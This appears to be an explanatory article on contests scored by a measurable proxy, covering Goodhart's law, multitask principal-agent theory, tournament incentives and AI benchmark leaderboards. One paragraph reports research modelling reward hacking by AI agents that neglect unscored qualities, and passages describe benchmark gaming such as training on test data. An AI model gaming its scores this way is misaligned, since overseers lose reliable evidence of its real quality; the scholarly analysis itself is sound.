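# Contests scored on a measurable proxy and the neglect of unmeasured quality

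## What a contest rewards and what it leaves out

In economics, a contest is a scheme in which one party, the sponsor, pays others, the entrants, according to how they rank against each other. Examples include prizes for inventions, architectural competitions, promotion races inside firms, and machine-learning competitions on sites such as Kaggle, where a company posts a dataset and pays the teams whose programs predict it best. Sponsors like to rank entrants by a numerical score, which is easy to compute and hard to argue with, but the score rarely covers everything the sponsor wants. A program can win on accuracy and still be slow, fragile, unsafe or impossible for anyone else to maintain. Work on those qualities takes time and does nothing for an entrant's rank, so the contest gives entrants a reason to skimp on them. Economists have studied this problem mostly in workplaces and schools,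 and computer scientists have also encountered it in the public rankings on which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now compete.

### A prize for the most accurate classifier

Suppose a hospital offers $100,000 for a program that sorts chest scans into healthy and diseased. It gives every team a few thousand scans together with their diagnoses, keeps back 2,000 others from the same machine, and pays the team whose program gets the most of those 2,000 right. The hospital is the sponsor and the teams are the entrants. Accuracy on the 2,000 scans is the *proxy score*: it decides the ranking, and it stands in for what the hospital really wants, which is a program its radiologists can rely on. Next year, however, the hospital will add a second scanner from a different manufacturer, and the program has to work there too. The contest rules do not mention this. Accuracy on the second scanner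 is therefore an *unmeasured quality*, something the sponsor values in an entry but leaves out of the score. (Unmeasured does not mean unmeasurable. The hospital could have borrowed scans from a neighbour that owns the other machine, and out of haste or thrift it didn't.)

Although the case is invented, differences between scanners are a real problem. A CT image's appearance depends on the scanner model, reconstruction settings, slice thickness and the patient's position. According to the review *Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Lung Disease Detection*, classifiers trained on one institution's images consistently do worse on images from other institutions, often much worse. The size of the drop depends on the program. *Automatic segmentation of liver structures in multi-phase MRI* compared programs that outline the liver and its blood vessels. One design's score for the hepatic veins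 fell from 0.65 to 0.51 (1 is a perfect match with the reference outline) on unfamiliar scanners, while a more conventional design still scored 0.83. A drop is not inevitable, though. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports a lung cancer classifier that did about equally well on slides from three makes of scanner (0.870, 0.877 and 0.884, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

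The hospital cannot tell from the proxy score which sort of program it is buying. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrated this difficulty with sets of models that performed about equally well on familiar data but behaved differently from one another on unfamiliar data.

A team with a month left can spend it raising its program's accuracy by another half point, or it can collect scans from other manufacturers' machines and train the program to ignore the differences. Only the half point can move the team up the ranking. Economists call it *effort substitution* when one kind of effort falls because another is better rewarded, as would happen here if the prize led the team to drop work on other scanners that it would otherwise have done.

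In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr gave the classic warning against rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, retells Kerr's example of a university that wants good teaching but promotes people for their research, which is easier to assess. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, later gave the problem its standard economic model.

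Goodhart's law is related to Kerr's warning about where work goes, but it concerns how useful the score still is as evidence once the work has gone there. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a passage reproduced in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The version in common use, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and appears in *Goodhart's Law*, a FORRT glossary entry for researchers. A hospital might reasonably have taken high accuracy as a sign of careful work all round before the contest, but it can no longer do so after teams have spent a year pursuing accuracy alone.

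### Cheating, overfitting and neglect

When a winning entry disappoints, people tend to say that someone "gamed" the contest. The term covers very different kinds of conduct, and a remedy for one kind may not stop another.

A team cheats if it obtains the 2,000 diagnoses and trains its program on them, or if it enters one program and delivers another, and the answer to both is enforcement. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on test data as the most direct form of gaming and, when a developer does it deliberately, as a kind of election fraud in which the datasets are the voters. Meta's 2025 release of its Llama 4 language models was closer to the second kind of cheating. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different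 models for different tests.

Overfitting needs no dishonesty. Every test of finite length has quirks and an element of luck, and a sponsor who picks the top score picks up the luck along with the skill. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and regard it as the one form of the effect that nobody can avoid. Its size is easy to work out. Suppose the hospital lets a team enter 27 versions of its classifier, all of them truly 90 per cent accurate, and counts only the best result. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or 0.67 percentage points. The expected gain from taking the best of K versions is

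E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where σ is the standard error and the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions the first factor is about 2, so the team can expect a top score of roughly 91.3 per cent from a program no better than its siblings. (Real versions of one program make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the gain.)

Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Only the top scorer's result became public. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applied the same formula to votes of this kind. With a median of 163 matches per model, luck in the voting alone gave a developer with 27 variants a projected 45-point rating advantage, enough to make neighbours in the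 ranking change places. With 3,464 votes per model, the advantage fell to 10 points. More test cases therefore reduce overfitting, but *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that halving the winner's expected excess takes about four times as many tasks.

With neglect, by contrast, the score is accurate. The team's program correctly classifies 93 per cent of scans from the first scanner, on any fresh sample the hospital draws. It fails on the second scanner because nobody on the team spent time on it. An investigator would find no misconduct. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe the same problem among developers of language models: a developer who knows which tasks a test covers has good reason to narrow its training to them, even if the test questions are perfectly protected against leaks.

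Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test. Opponents of paying teachers by test results also worried that honest teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The economic theory of distorted effort is about this second problem.

Developers often train on material that resembles a benchmark in format and subject but excludes the test questions, which specialists call training on the test task. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, say that this need not be a sign of cheating, and it isn't plain overfitting either, since the gain may well hold up on new questions of the same type. How the sponsor benefits is less clear. Chen and colleagues model such effort as raising the score while leaving the model's capability unchanged. Truong and colleagues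 assume that developers do improve on whatever the test measures, so society loses only what the effort could have achieved elsewhere. In an analysis of Chatbot Arena summarised in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, access to the site's own data raised performance on Arena-type questions by up to 112 per cent, with no matching gains on other tests. This looks closer to Chen and colleagues' assumption.

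Neglect is also the hardest of the three to establish. Classifiers lose accuracy on unfamiliar scanners in research without prizes too, so a winner's failure on the second scanner does not by itself show that the contest did any harm. Showing harm would require knowing what the same teams would have done under a different prize or a broader score.

### Benchmarks as contests without a cash prize

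A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a leaderboard is the public table of results. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compete for the top of several leaderboards. There is usually no prize money, but a place near the top affects reputation, how buyers compare products, investors' judgement and procurement, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, likewise cite consumers, investors and technology companies that treat rankings on Arena (the current name of Chatbot Arena) as economically relevant. Developers therefore spend money to improve their scores, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports of companies using hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to get top scores on tests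 such as ARC-AGI. Academics compete on scores too, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes a complaint that the field is "turning into a giant leaderboard", where publication depends on the numbers.

Chen and colleagues write a developer's payoff as

U = R(rank) − c(e)

where R(rank) is the value of a given place in the table, in users and visibility for instance, and c(e) is the cost of the effort e that the developer puts into the benchmark. The hospital's $100,000 would fit into R just as well. An unmeasured quality has no place in the formula, except as a further expense. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, let developers divide their investment among several capabilities, such as mathematics and coding, each with its own weight in the comparison, and they call the resulting game a multidimensional contest. In their model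 a capability with a weight of zero earns a developer nothing, unless work on it happens to improve another capability that does count.

The comparison is imperfect because a hospital can change its prize, but benchmark organizers cannot change what the market pays for first place. Chen and colleagues observe that organizers mainly control the method of evaluation. A benchmark also has many first places, since a developer may care about having the best model below a certain price or the best with downloadable weights. Hays and colleagues base their account of developers' motives on such sub-rankings.

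A more serious objection is that buyers eventually use what they buy. An unreliable model can top a table and still lose customers, so the market rewards some qualities outside the score, though it is hard to say how much, while a one-off prize does not reward them at all. Raman and colleagues found that usage spread across more developers even as the top of the Arena ranking grew more crowded, and that developers kept distinct strengths, which suggests that buyers look at more than rank. But Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a public benchmark can hide the value of targeted improvements in reliability, and buyers will hardly pay extra for an improvement they cannot see. A benchmark score therefore probably has less influence than the score in the hospital's contest, but it still has some. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and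 Variance*, go further, arguing that the choice and weighting of test items determine which capabilities laboratories invest in next.

### What the evidence can show

A mathematical model starts from assumptions about what entrants want and can do, and derives how they will divide their effort. It can show that neglect follows from certain conditions and which rule change would remove it. Real entrants may not meet those conditions, however, and small differences in the set-up can greatly change the result. Chen and colleagues prove that current leaderboards generally have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing its own effort alone, so developers' efforts never settle. Raman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium does exist if the returns to investment diminish fast enough. Much of the disagreement comes from the payoffs. Chen and colleagues reward developers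 by exact place, so a tiny difference can separate first from second, while Raman and colleagues reward them by their expected share of head-to-head wins, which changes smoothly.

Experiments provide the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to different pay schemes and measure both the output that earned money and the quality that did not, so they can attribute a systematic difference to the pay. But participants tend to do simple tasks for modest sums over a short time, so the results may not apply to an engineering team with a year's work and a company's reputation at stake.

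Records of real contests show how people compete when the stakes are real. Many Kaggle entrants publish their code, which *Performance Manipulation* (2026) used to measure how they spent their effort. The winning method from the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict film ratings, is also available to examine. But few records include a second run of the same contest with a different prize or scoring rule.

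Sponsors already use rules to prevent the neglect of unmeasured quality, including minimum standards, inspections of the leading entries and hidden test tasks. The use of a rule shows that some sponsor thought the problem worth the expense and that entrants were willing to compete under it. It is much weaker evidence that the rule works, because sponsors who add a rule seldom run the contest again without it.

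## The theory of effort on scored and unscored work

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a single agent works for a principal who can measure some parts of the job better than others. The agent decides how to divide effort among the parts and is not ranked against anyone. The hospital would fit this model if it dropped the contest, hired one team and paid it for each point of accuracy on the first scanner. Economists call this a piece rate, meaning a set amount per unit of measured output, regardless of what anyone else produces. Rank-based prizes add their own incentive, but paying one team a piece rate is enough to produce neglect of the unmeasured parts.

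### Two kinds of effort, one of them paid

Let e₁ be scored effort, which raises accuracy on the first scanner, and e₂ be unscored effort, which makes the program work on other scanners. The hospital pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of e₁, and nothing for e₂. C(e₁, e₂) measures the time and trouble this effort takes the team.

The argument depends on two assumptions about the team's effort. First, scored and unscored effort are *substitutes*: the more the team does of one, the harder it becomes to do more of the other, as happens when the same few engineers must do both. Second, the team would put in some unscored effort without any reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people enjoy work up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a study of Chinese factory workers, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) justify the same assumption by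 citing boredom and workers' concern for their employer.

A team looking after its own interests expands each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. A unit of scored effort brings in α and a unit of unscored effort brings in nothing. If the hospital raises α, the team does more scored work, which makes unscored work more expensive at the margin. Since the pay for unscored work is still zero, the team cuts back on it until the last unit again costs nothing. Hong and colleagues give a short proof that this happens with any smooth, strictly convex cost function in which the efforts are substitutes. The rate of exchange is

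change in e₂ = −(C₁₂ / C₂₂) × change in e₁

where C₁₂ is the amount by which a unit of scored effort raises the marginal cost of unscored effort, and C₂₂ is the amount by which unscored effort raises its own marginal cost.

An illustration with invented numbers makes the trade visible. Let the cost be

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂ − e₁ − e₂

The term ½e₁e₂ makes the two efforts substitutes, and the two negative terms represent the team's enjoyment of the first stretch of work. Setting marginal cost equal to marginal pay gives e₁ + ½e₂ − 1 = α and e₂ + ½e₁ − 1 = 0, so e₁ = ⅔ + 4α/3 and e₂ = ⅔ − 2α/3. The last three columns of the table show the work's value to the hospital before pay is subtracted, if a unit of scored effort is worth 1 and a unit of unscored effort is worth 1, 2 or 3.

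| Reward α | Scored effort | Unscored effort | Value if unscored is worth 1 | Value if worth 2 | Value if worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

For each unit of scored effort the reward adds, unscored effort falls by half a unit. The reward therefore helps a hospital that values the two equally and hurts one that values unscored effort more than twice as much as scored effort. The score rises equally fast in both cases.

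The hospital must also pay the team enough to make the job worth taking, so in the end it bears the team's costs as well. If B₁ and B₂ are the values of a unit of scored and unscored effort, the rate that leaves the two parties best off together is

α* = B₁ − ½B₂

When both values are 1, the best rate is 0.5. A rate of 1, which pays the team the full worth of its scored work, leaves the parties no better off than no reward. Even the best rate yields only a quarter of the gain the hospital could get by dictating both efforts.

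### The case for weak incentives

When unscored effort is worth twice as much as scored effort, the formula gives a rate of zero, so the team earns a flat wage. Above that ratio the rate is negative, which implies that the hospital should charge the team for accuracy. This would hardly work in practice, because the team could avoid the charge by making its program worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that it may be best to offer no incentive for an activity, even one that the principal wants and can measure perfectly.

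Earlier theory could not explain this. In the standard model with one task, the only argument for weak incentives was risk. A noisy measure makes an employee's pay depend on luck, and a cautious employee wants compensation for that. With two tasks, a precise score no longer justifies a strong reward, though noise still matters. In the illustration, noise divides the best rate by 1 + ¾rσ², where r is the team's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the score.

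The result is starkest when the efforts are perfect substitutes, so that the strain on the worker depends only on total hours. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner hires a builder and could offer a bonus for finishing on time. Courtesy and attention to detail also matter, but nobody can measure them, and the model assumes that the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the builder to spend every hour on finishing on time. With a flat fee, the builder still works until another hour would be unpleasant, has no reason to prefer one task to another, and so does what the homeowner asks. The flat fee is better even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The example assumes a very obliging builder, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another reason why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling: customers keep changing the design, which would void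 a deadline.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes two ways an employer can encourage quality. The employer can pay for quality, even if the measure of it is poor, or pay less for quantity, so that workers lose less pay by being careful. If there is no measure of quality, only the second is possible.

Two patterns in business fit this account. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees own the long-run value of the business, so they have a reason to look after it that a salaried manager on a strong sales bonus would lack. Among electronics firms, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff.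 The theory expects such staff to earn lower commissions than independent agents. These patterns are weak evidence, since the model was offered to explain them and neither shows quality falling when a reward goes up.

Firms can use weak incentives partly because they have other means of control. They can forbid outside work, set office hours and write rules. They can also give the easily measured tasks to one employee on strong incentives and the rest to another on weak ones. A contest sponsor has few of these controls. The hospital does not supervise the teams, and it cannot assign accuracy to one team and robustness to another when it needs both in the same program. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that output and quality cannot always be separated. A smaller prize should make teams neglect unscored work less, but it also makes them work less on the score, and replacing the prize with a flat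 payment would end the contest.

### How far the score points away from the goal

A score can miss some valuable work, and it can also reward work of no value. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) studied the general case, in which pay depends on something other than the principal's objective. He showed that such contracts generally fall short of the ideal even when the agent is indifferent to risk, and that the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

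Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version. Let the value of the work be f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ and the score g₁e₁ + g₂e₂, and let the efforts cost ½e₁² + ½e₂², so that neither makes the other dearer. The best reward per point of score is then

α* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

Here f and g are arrows whose coordinates are the weights, |f| and |g| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths adjusts for scale, because each point should earn less if a little effort moves the score a lot. The cosine measures alignment, and is 1 when the score weights the two efforts in the same proportions as the principal does, and 0 when the arrows are at right angles and the score rewards nothing of value. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, uses the same angle to measure the distortion of effort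 and the resulting loss. In Gibbons's version, the best contract yields a fraction cos²θ of the surplus the principal could get by controlling effort directly.

If the hospital values both scanners equally but scores only the first, the arrows are (1, 1) and (1, 0), the angle between them is 45 degrees, and half the possible surplus is lost. If instead only one activity has value, but a second, worthless one raises the score equally, the angle and the loss are the same. The best rate, however, drops from 1 to 0.5 because the principal is now also paying for the worthless activity. Thiele cites AT&T, which paid software engineers by the line of code and got programs longer than they needed to be. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in an estimated $2.6 million,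 and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

Gibbons credits Baker's later work with clearing up a common confusion about what makes a good measure. A high correlation between two measures does not show that work done to raise one will raise the other. A company's earnings and its share price, for example, may move together simply because both follow the business cycle, yet a manager paid on earnings can still neglect the long run. Goodhart's law can arise in the same way, since accuracy on the first scanner may correlate with all-round care only until the hospital starts paying for accuracy.

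In Gibbons's model, the two efforts do not compete. A badly aligned score wastes money or forgoes value, but a small reward still does some good as long as the angle between the score and the sponsor's value is below 90 degrees. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the efforts do compete, so even a small reward can do net harm. A sponsor therefore needs to know what else the entrants would have been doing, as well as how well the score matches what it wants.

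### When the prediction fails

The harm arises only if teams would put in some effort unpaid. Without the terms −e₁ and −e₂ in the illustration, a team with no reward does nothing, and a team with a reward of 0.5 does 0.5 units of scored work and still no unscored work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that economists had long treated unpaid effort as a harmless detail, which it is when there is only one task. A contest can therefore draw effort away from robustness only if it attracts researchers already working on it, rather than people who would otherwise have ignored chest scans.

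Efforts may also be *complements*, each making the other easier. A team that builds good testing tools to raise its score can also use them on images from another machine. Changing the sign of the term ½e₁e₂ gives 2 units of each effort without a reward, and 3.33 scored and 2.67 unscored units at α = 1, so a reward for the score now increases both. The efforts are complements only if one makes the other easier for the team, and the hospital's need for a program that works on both scanners does not make them so. Whether efforts are substitutes or complements has to be determined for each job. Thiele recounts that after the University of Rochester's business school introduced a new evaluation system in the early 1990s, teaching improved and research declined. This suggests that teaching and research were substitutes there, though a before-and-after comparison at one school cannot rule out other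 causes.

Some agents care about quality for its own sake. If the team in the original illustration values each unit of unscored effort at v, its unscored effort becomes ⅔ + 4v/3 − 2α/3, so a v half the size of the reward α is enough to keep it at 0.67. The reward still displaces as much unscored effort as before, but from a higher starting point. A team that minds more and more as quality falls would give up less unscored effort.

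Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the idea to AI systems trained on a score. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort and puts weight λ on the score and 1 − λ on the designer's real goal. In their model, the agent puts too little effort into the unscored qualities whenever λ is above zero, whatever the training method. This follows almost directly from assuming that the score has some influence, so the size of λ matters more than the theorem. For example, if two qualities are equally important, only one is scored (at its true weight), and returns grow with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored quality when λ = 0.5 and 55% when λ = 0.1. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

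The prediction also weakens when quality is discovered later and the agent expects to still be there. In the illustration, an expected future reward for unscored effort works as v does, so it too need only be half as large as the reward for the score. Hong and colleagues therefore limit the theory to one-off dealings or quality that the principal never observes. Employers use such rewards. Gibbons reports that at Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. No court can enforce a promise to reward such qualities, so workers can rely on it only if the employer values its reputation more than the money it would save by breaking its word. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, find that better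 objective measures sometimes justify more reliance on subjective ones, because they make the relationship more valuable and the employer loses more by breaking its promise.

A contest winner may take the prize money and leave before the second scanner arrives. Selective audits can reveal poor performance there sooner. Without them, the sponsor depends on the winner wanting further work. Holmström warns that career incentives can be as lopsided as bonuses, because some signs of performance are more visible than others. A team that wins its next job because of past contest scores has much the same reason to neglect the second scanner as a team paid directly for its score.

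## Why ranking entrants strengthens the pull of the score

The hospital pays $100,000 to the team that finishes first and nothing to the others. Gaining half a point of accuracy raises a team's chance of winning, so the half point is worth something on average, even though the contest sets no rate of pay per point. That value corresponds to α, the reward for scored effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The hospital would write α into the contract if it paid a piece rate, but in a contest α depends on the prize, how much luck affects the scores and how close the rivals are, and it can become very large without anyone having chosen it.

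### From a prize to a reward per point

Lazear and Rosen (1981) set out the standard model of such contests in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. They used it to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that gives everyone lower down a reason to work for it.

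In their model two entrants each choose an effort, and each one's score is that effort plus a random error. The higher score wins, by whatever margin. Let W be the prize spread, the difference in value between winning and losing. A team wins if its lead in effort is larger than its rival's advantage in luck, so its chance of winning is

P = G(own effort − rival's effort)

where G is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors. A little more effort raises this chance by g, the density of that difference. Two equally able teams will choose the same effort, which puts the gap between them at zero, and the reward for a unit of scored effort is

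α = W × g(0)

The density at zero measures how likely a near tie is, and only in a near tie can a little extra effort change the winner. If the errors are normal and independent, each with standard deviation σ, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), and

α = 0.282 W / σ

Adding the same amount to the winner's and the loser's prize changes nothing here, though it may persuade more teams to enter.

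Suppose two teams enter the hospital's contest with programs that are about 90 per cent accurate. On 2,000 scans the standard error is 0.67 percentage points, so an extra point of accuracy is worth about $42,000 to either team. The true figure could be higher, because both programs will probably fail on many of the same difficult scans, and shared errors cancel out in a ranking. If the teams' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a point is worth about $59,000. The figure could also be lower, because a team starting work doesn't know which of its ideas will succeed, and this luck also belongs in σ. The model treats a score as effort plus luck, but Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, show that a large class of other contests gives entrants the same incentives.

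*The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems* (Becker and Huselid, 1992) offers a rough test of how prize spread affects contestants. It studied 28 American stock-car races from 1990 and found that drivers performed better when the prize spread was wider, with almost all of the gain at spreads below the average. It also counted the laps run at reduced speed after accidents, as a measure of safety, which the finishing order does not measure directly. Overall, the number of slow laps had no relation to the spread. Among the races with the very highest spreads, each additional $1,000 of spread went with over 10 per cent more slow laps, while in the other races a wider spread went with fewer. The increase rests on three races at most, and it shrank considerably when Becker and Huselid added the Daytona race, the richest of the season. A crash also usually ruins the driver's own result,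 so racing does partly reward safety. The study supports a link between prize spread and performance much better than it supports one between prize spread and neglect.

### Why a more precise score deepens the neglect

In the earlier two-effort illustration, a reward of α leads to scored effort of ⅔ + 4α/3 and unscored effort of ⅔ − 2α/3. The table applies these formulas with the prize spread fixed at 4, so only the noise changes.

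| Noise in each score, σ | Reward α | Scored effort | Unscored effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.51 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.26 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.13 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

If the sponsor changes only the test's accuracy, halving the noise from 2.26 to 1.13, the reward for scored work doubles and teams stop working on the second scanner. A piece rate would not have this effect on a risk-neutral team, because the contract fixes its pay per point regardless of the noise.

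A longer test is the usual way to reduce overfitting, but it makes neglect worse. If sampling is the only source of noise, increasing the hospital's test from 2,000 scans to 8,000 raises the value of a point from $42,000 to $84,000. The rise is smaller if much of the uncertainty comes from luck in the research, which extra scans don't reduce.

Under Lazear and Rosen's theory, the contest in the last row of the table is also the best one for a sponsor who values a unit of scored effort at 1 and cares about nothing else. Their rule is to set the prize spread so that α equals the full value of the work. With normal noise, that spread is 3.54σ, or 4 when σ is 1.13. If a hospital followed this rule without accounting for its second scanner, entrants would do no work on that scanner.

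The variance of noise is only a rough guide to its effect on effort. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compare two distributions of noise between −1 and 1, one in which small errors are the most common and one in which large errors are. The second has three times the variance, yet both lead to the same effort in contests of two or three entrants because they make a near tie equally likely. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that reducing noise always raises effort, whatever the prizes and the number of entrants, only if it brings every pair of quantiles of the distribution at least as close together. Halving the standard deviation of normal noise meets this condition.

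The calculation no longer holds when there is very little noise. In the illustration this happens below a σ of about 0.6, where each team would have to do about 2.9 units of scored work to match the other. A team facing such a rival would be better off giving up the prize and doing only the work it enjoys. But then the rival could do less too, which would make the prize worth pursuing again, so no fixed pair of efforts is stable. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests are feasible only if chance is a significant factor. Drugov and Ryvkin note that with too little noise some entrants drop out and effort declines. In the illustration a team that gives up goes back to 0.67 units of unscored work, but this hardly helps the hospital, which is buying the winner's program.

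### Many entrants close together

One might expect a hundred teams to feel the pull of the score more than two do. If the teams are equally able and cannot see one another's results, each of them feels it less. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, derive the reward for any number of entrants, k. A little extra effort now matters only if the team would otherwise have tied with the best of its k − 1 rivals. For normal noise their expression comes to

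α = (W / kσ) × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_k)]

with the same expected maximum as in the calculation of a lucky top score. The reward is the same for three entrants as for two, and then it falls. With ten it is 55 per cent of the two-entrant figure and with a hundred it is 9 per cent. For σ = 1.13 in the illustration, unscored effort recovers from zero with two teams to 0.30 with ten and 0.61 with a hundred.

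Real entrants differ in ability, and the sponsor cares most about the ones likely to win. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* covers 755 software contests that assigned 2,775 contestants at random. Most people performed worse when there were more rivals, but the most skilled performed better. If this reflects effort, a large field may strengthen the pull of the score on the teams whose work the sponsor will use.

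Entrants also often know where they stand. Suppose the hospital publishes a running table of results on the 2,000 scans, and in the last week several teams are two scans behind the leader. For any of those teams, three more correct scans, or 0.15 of a percentage point, could be worth the entire $100,000. A piece rate would pay little for such a small gain. A contest prize cannot be divided this way, so all of it depends on the gap between first and second place, however small.

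The gain may hardly matter to patients. If each scanner produces 10,000 scans a year, the extra 0.15 points mean 15 more correct results on the first scanner. A program that is five points less accurate on the second scanner gets 500 more scans wrong there. The team will still spend its last week on the smaller gain, because only accuracy on the first scanner can win the prize.

The incentive weakens as the gap between entrants widens. In the two-entrant model, if one team is ahead by two standard deviations of the difference in luck, an extra unit of effort is worth only 14 per cent of what it would be worth if the teams were level. The model of Raman and colleagues has the same pattern. With the usual formula for win probabilities, an improvement is worth most against a rival of equal strength. But developers in that model are rewarded by their average share of wins, so no single small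 gain can bring in a whole prize.

Scores at the top of AI leaderboards are often very close. *SOTA or Luck?* examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, and found that 13 of 173 models belonged to a leading group that the benchmark could not reliably rank. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points, or four tasks. Seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points that luck added to the leaders' score. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks examined had more than one model in the leading group. Such small differences can decide first place, but these figures don't show whether a four-task gain came from a month of tuning for the benchmark or from a better model.

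More direct evidence comes from biathlon, in which athletes ski several laps and stop to shoot at targets. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, measured how fast athletes skied just before the final round of shooting. Athletes with more rivals nearby, or with closer ones, skied faster, and those who skied faster missed more shots. Missed shots carry a penalty in time or distance, so accuracy is part of the score and they were taking a risk within the rules. This is relevant to the hospital because close competition seems to make people favour speed over care even when carelessness is punished. However, some of the extra speed may come from skiing in another athlete's slipstream.

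### The case that ranking makes no difference

Lazear and Rosen's best-known result seems to contradict much of this. If entrants are indifferent to risk, a contest and a piece rate can produce the same effort. The sponsor sets the prize spread W so that W × g(0) equals the piece rate it would have paid, and if the score becomes more precise, the sponsor cuts the spread in proportion. In the illustration, a hospital that values both kinds of effort at 1 wants α = 0.5. It can match that incentive in a two-team contest with a prize spread of 1.77σ, which is 4 when σ is 2.26 and 2 when σ is 1.13. On this view, the table above shows only what happens when a sponsor fails to adjust its prize.

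The objection is correct. Ranking does the additional damage when the prize stays the same while the noise falls or the field becomes more even. But this is likely in practice, because a sponsor normally announces the prize before it knows who will enter or how close they will be, and reducing it mid-contest would break a promise. On an AI leaderboard, the market sets the value of first place, so nobody can reduce it when the benchmark becomes more precise. Even a perfectly chosen prize does no better than the best piece rate on accuracy.

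Franckx, D'Amato and Brose (2004), in *Multitask Rank Order Tournaments*, make a stronger claim for contests. Their two entrants each perform several tasks. The sponsor observes a signal for every task, made up of the effort on it, an error specific to the entrant and an error common to both. It announces a weight for each task, adds up the weighted signals and awards the prize to the higher total. An entrant then expands each task until its marginal cost equals

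W × g(0) × the task's weight

where g now refers to the difference in luck between the two totals. If entrants are indifferent to risk, the sponsor can give each task a weight equal to its marginal value and choose W so that W × g(0) = 1. Every task then earns exactly what it is worth, and the entrants choose the efforts that the sponsor would have dictated.

Suppose the hospital could test programs on both scanners, each with independent noise of 1.13. It would give the two results equal weight and set a prize spread of about 5.7. Each team would do 1.33 units of each kind of work, for a total value of 2.67, compared with 2.00 when the hospital scored only accuracy on the first scanner and set a spread of 4. Adding a task can also redirect effort in real contests. *Contest in Multitasking* (2023) describes how Chinese county officials who were at a disadvantage in economic work shifted their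 effort towards ecological work once that counted towards promotion too.

This does not solve the hospital's original problem, because Franckx and colleagues assume that every task has a signal and that the sponsor can choose both the weights and the prize spread. An unmeasured quality has no signal for the hospital to weight, so its weight in the total is zero, and the expression above is zero for any prize. The neglect that occurred under a piece rate therefore returns, and a larger prize makes it worse.

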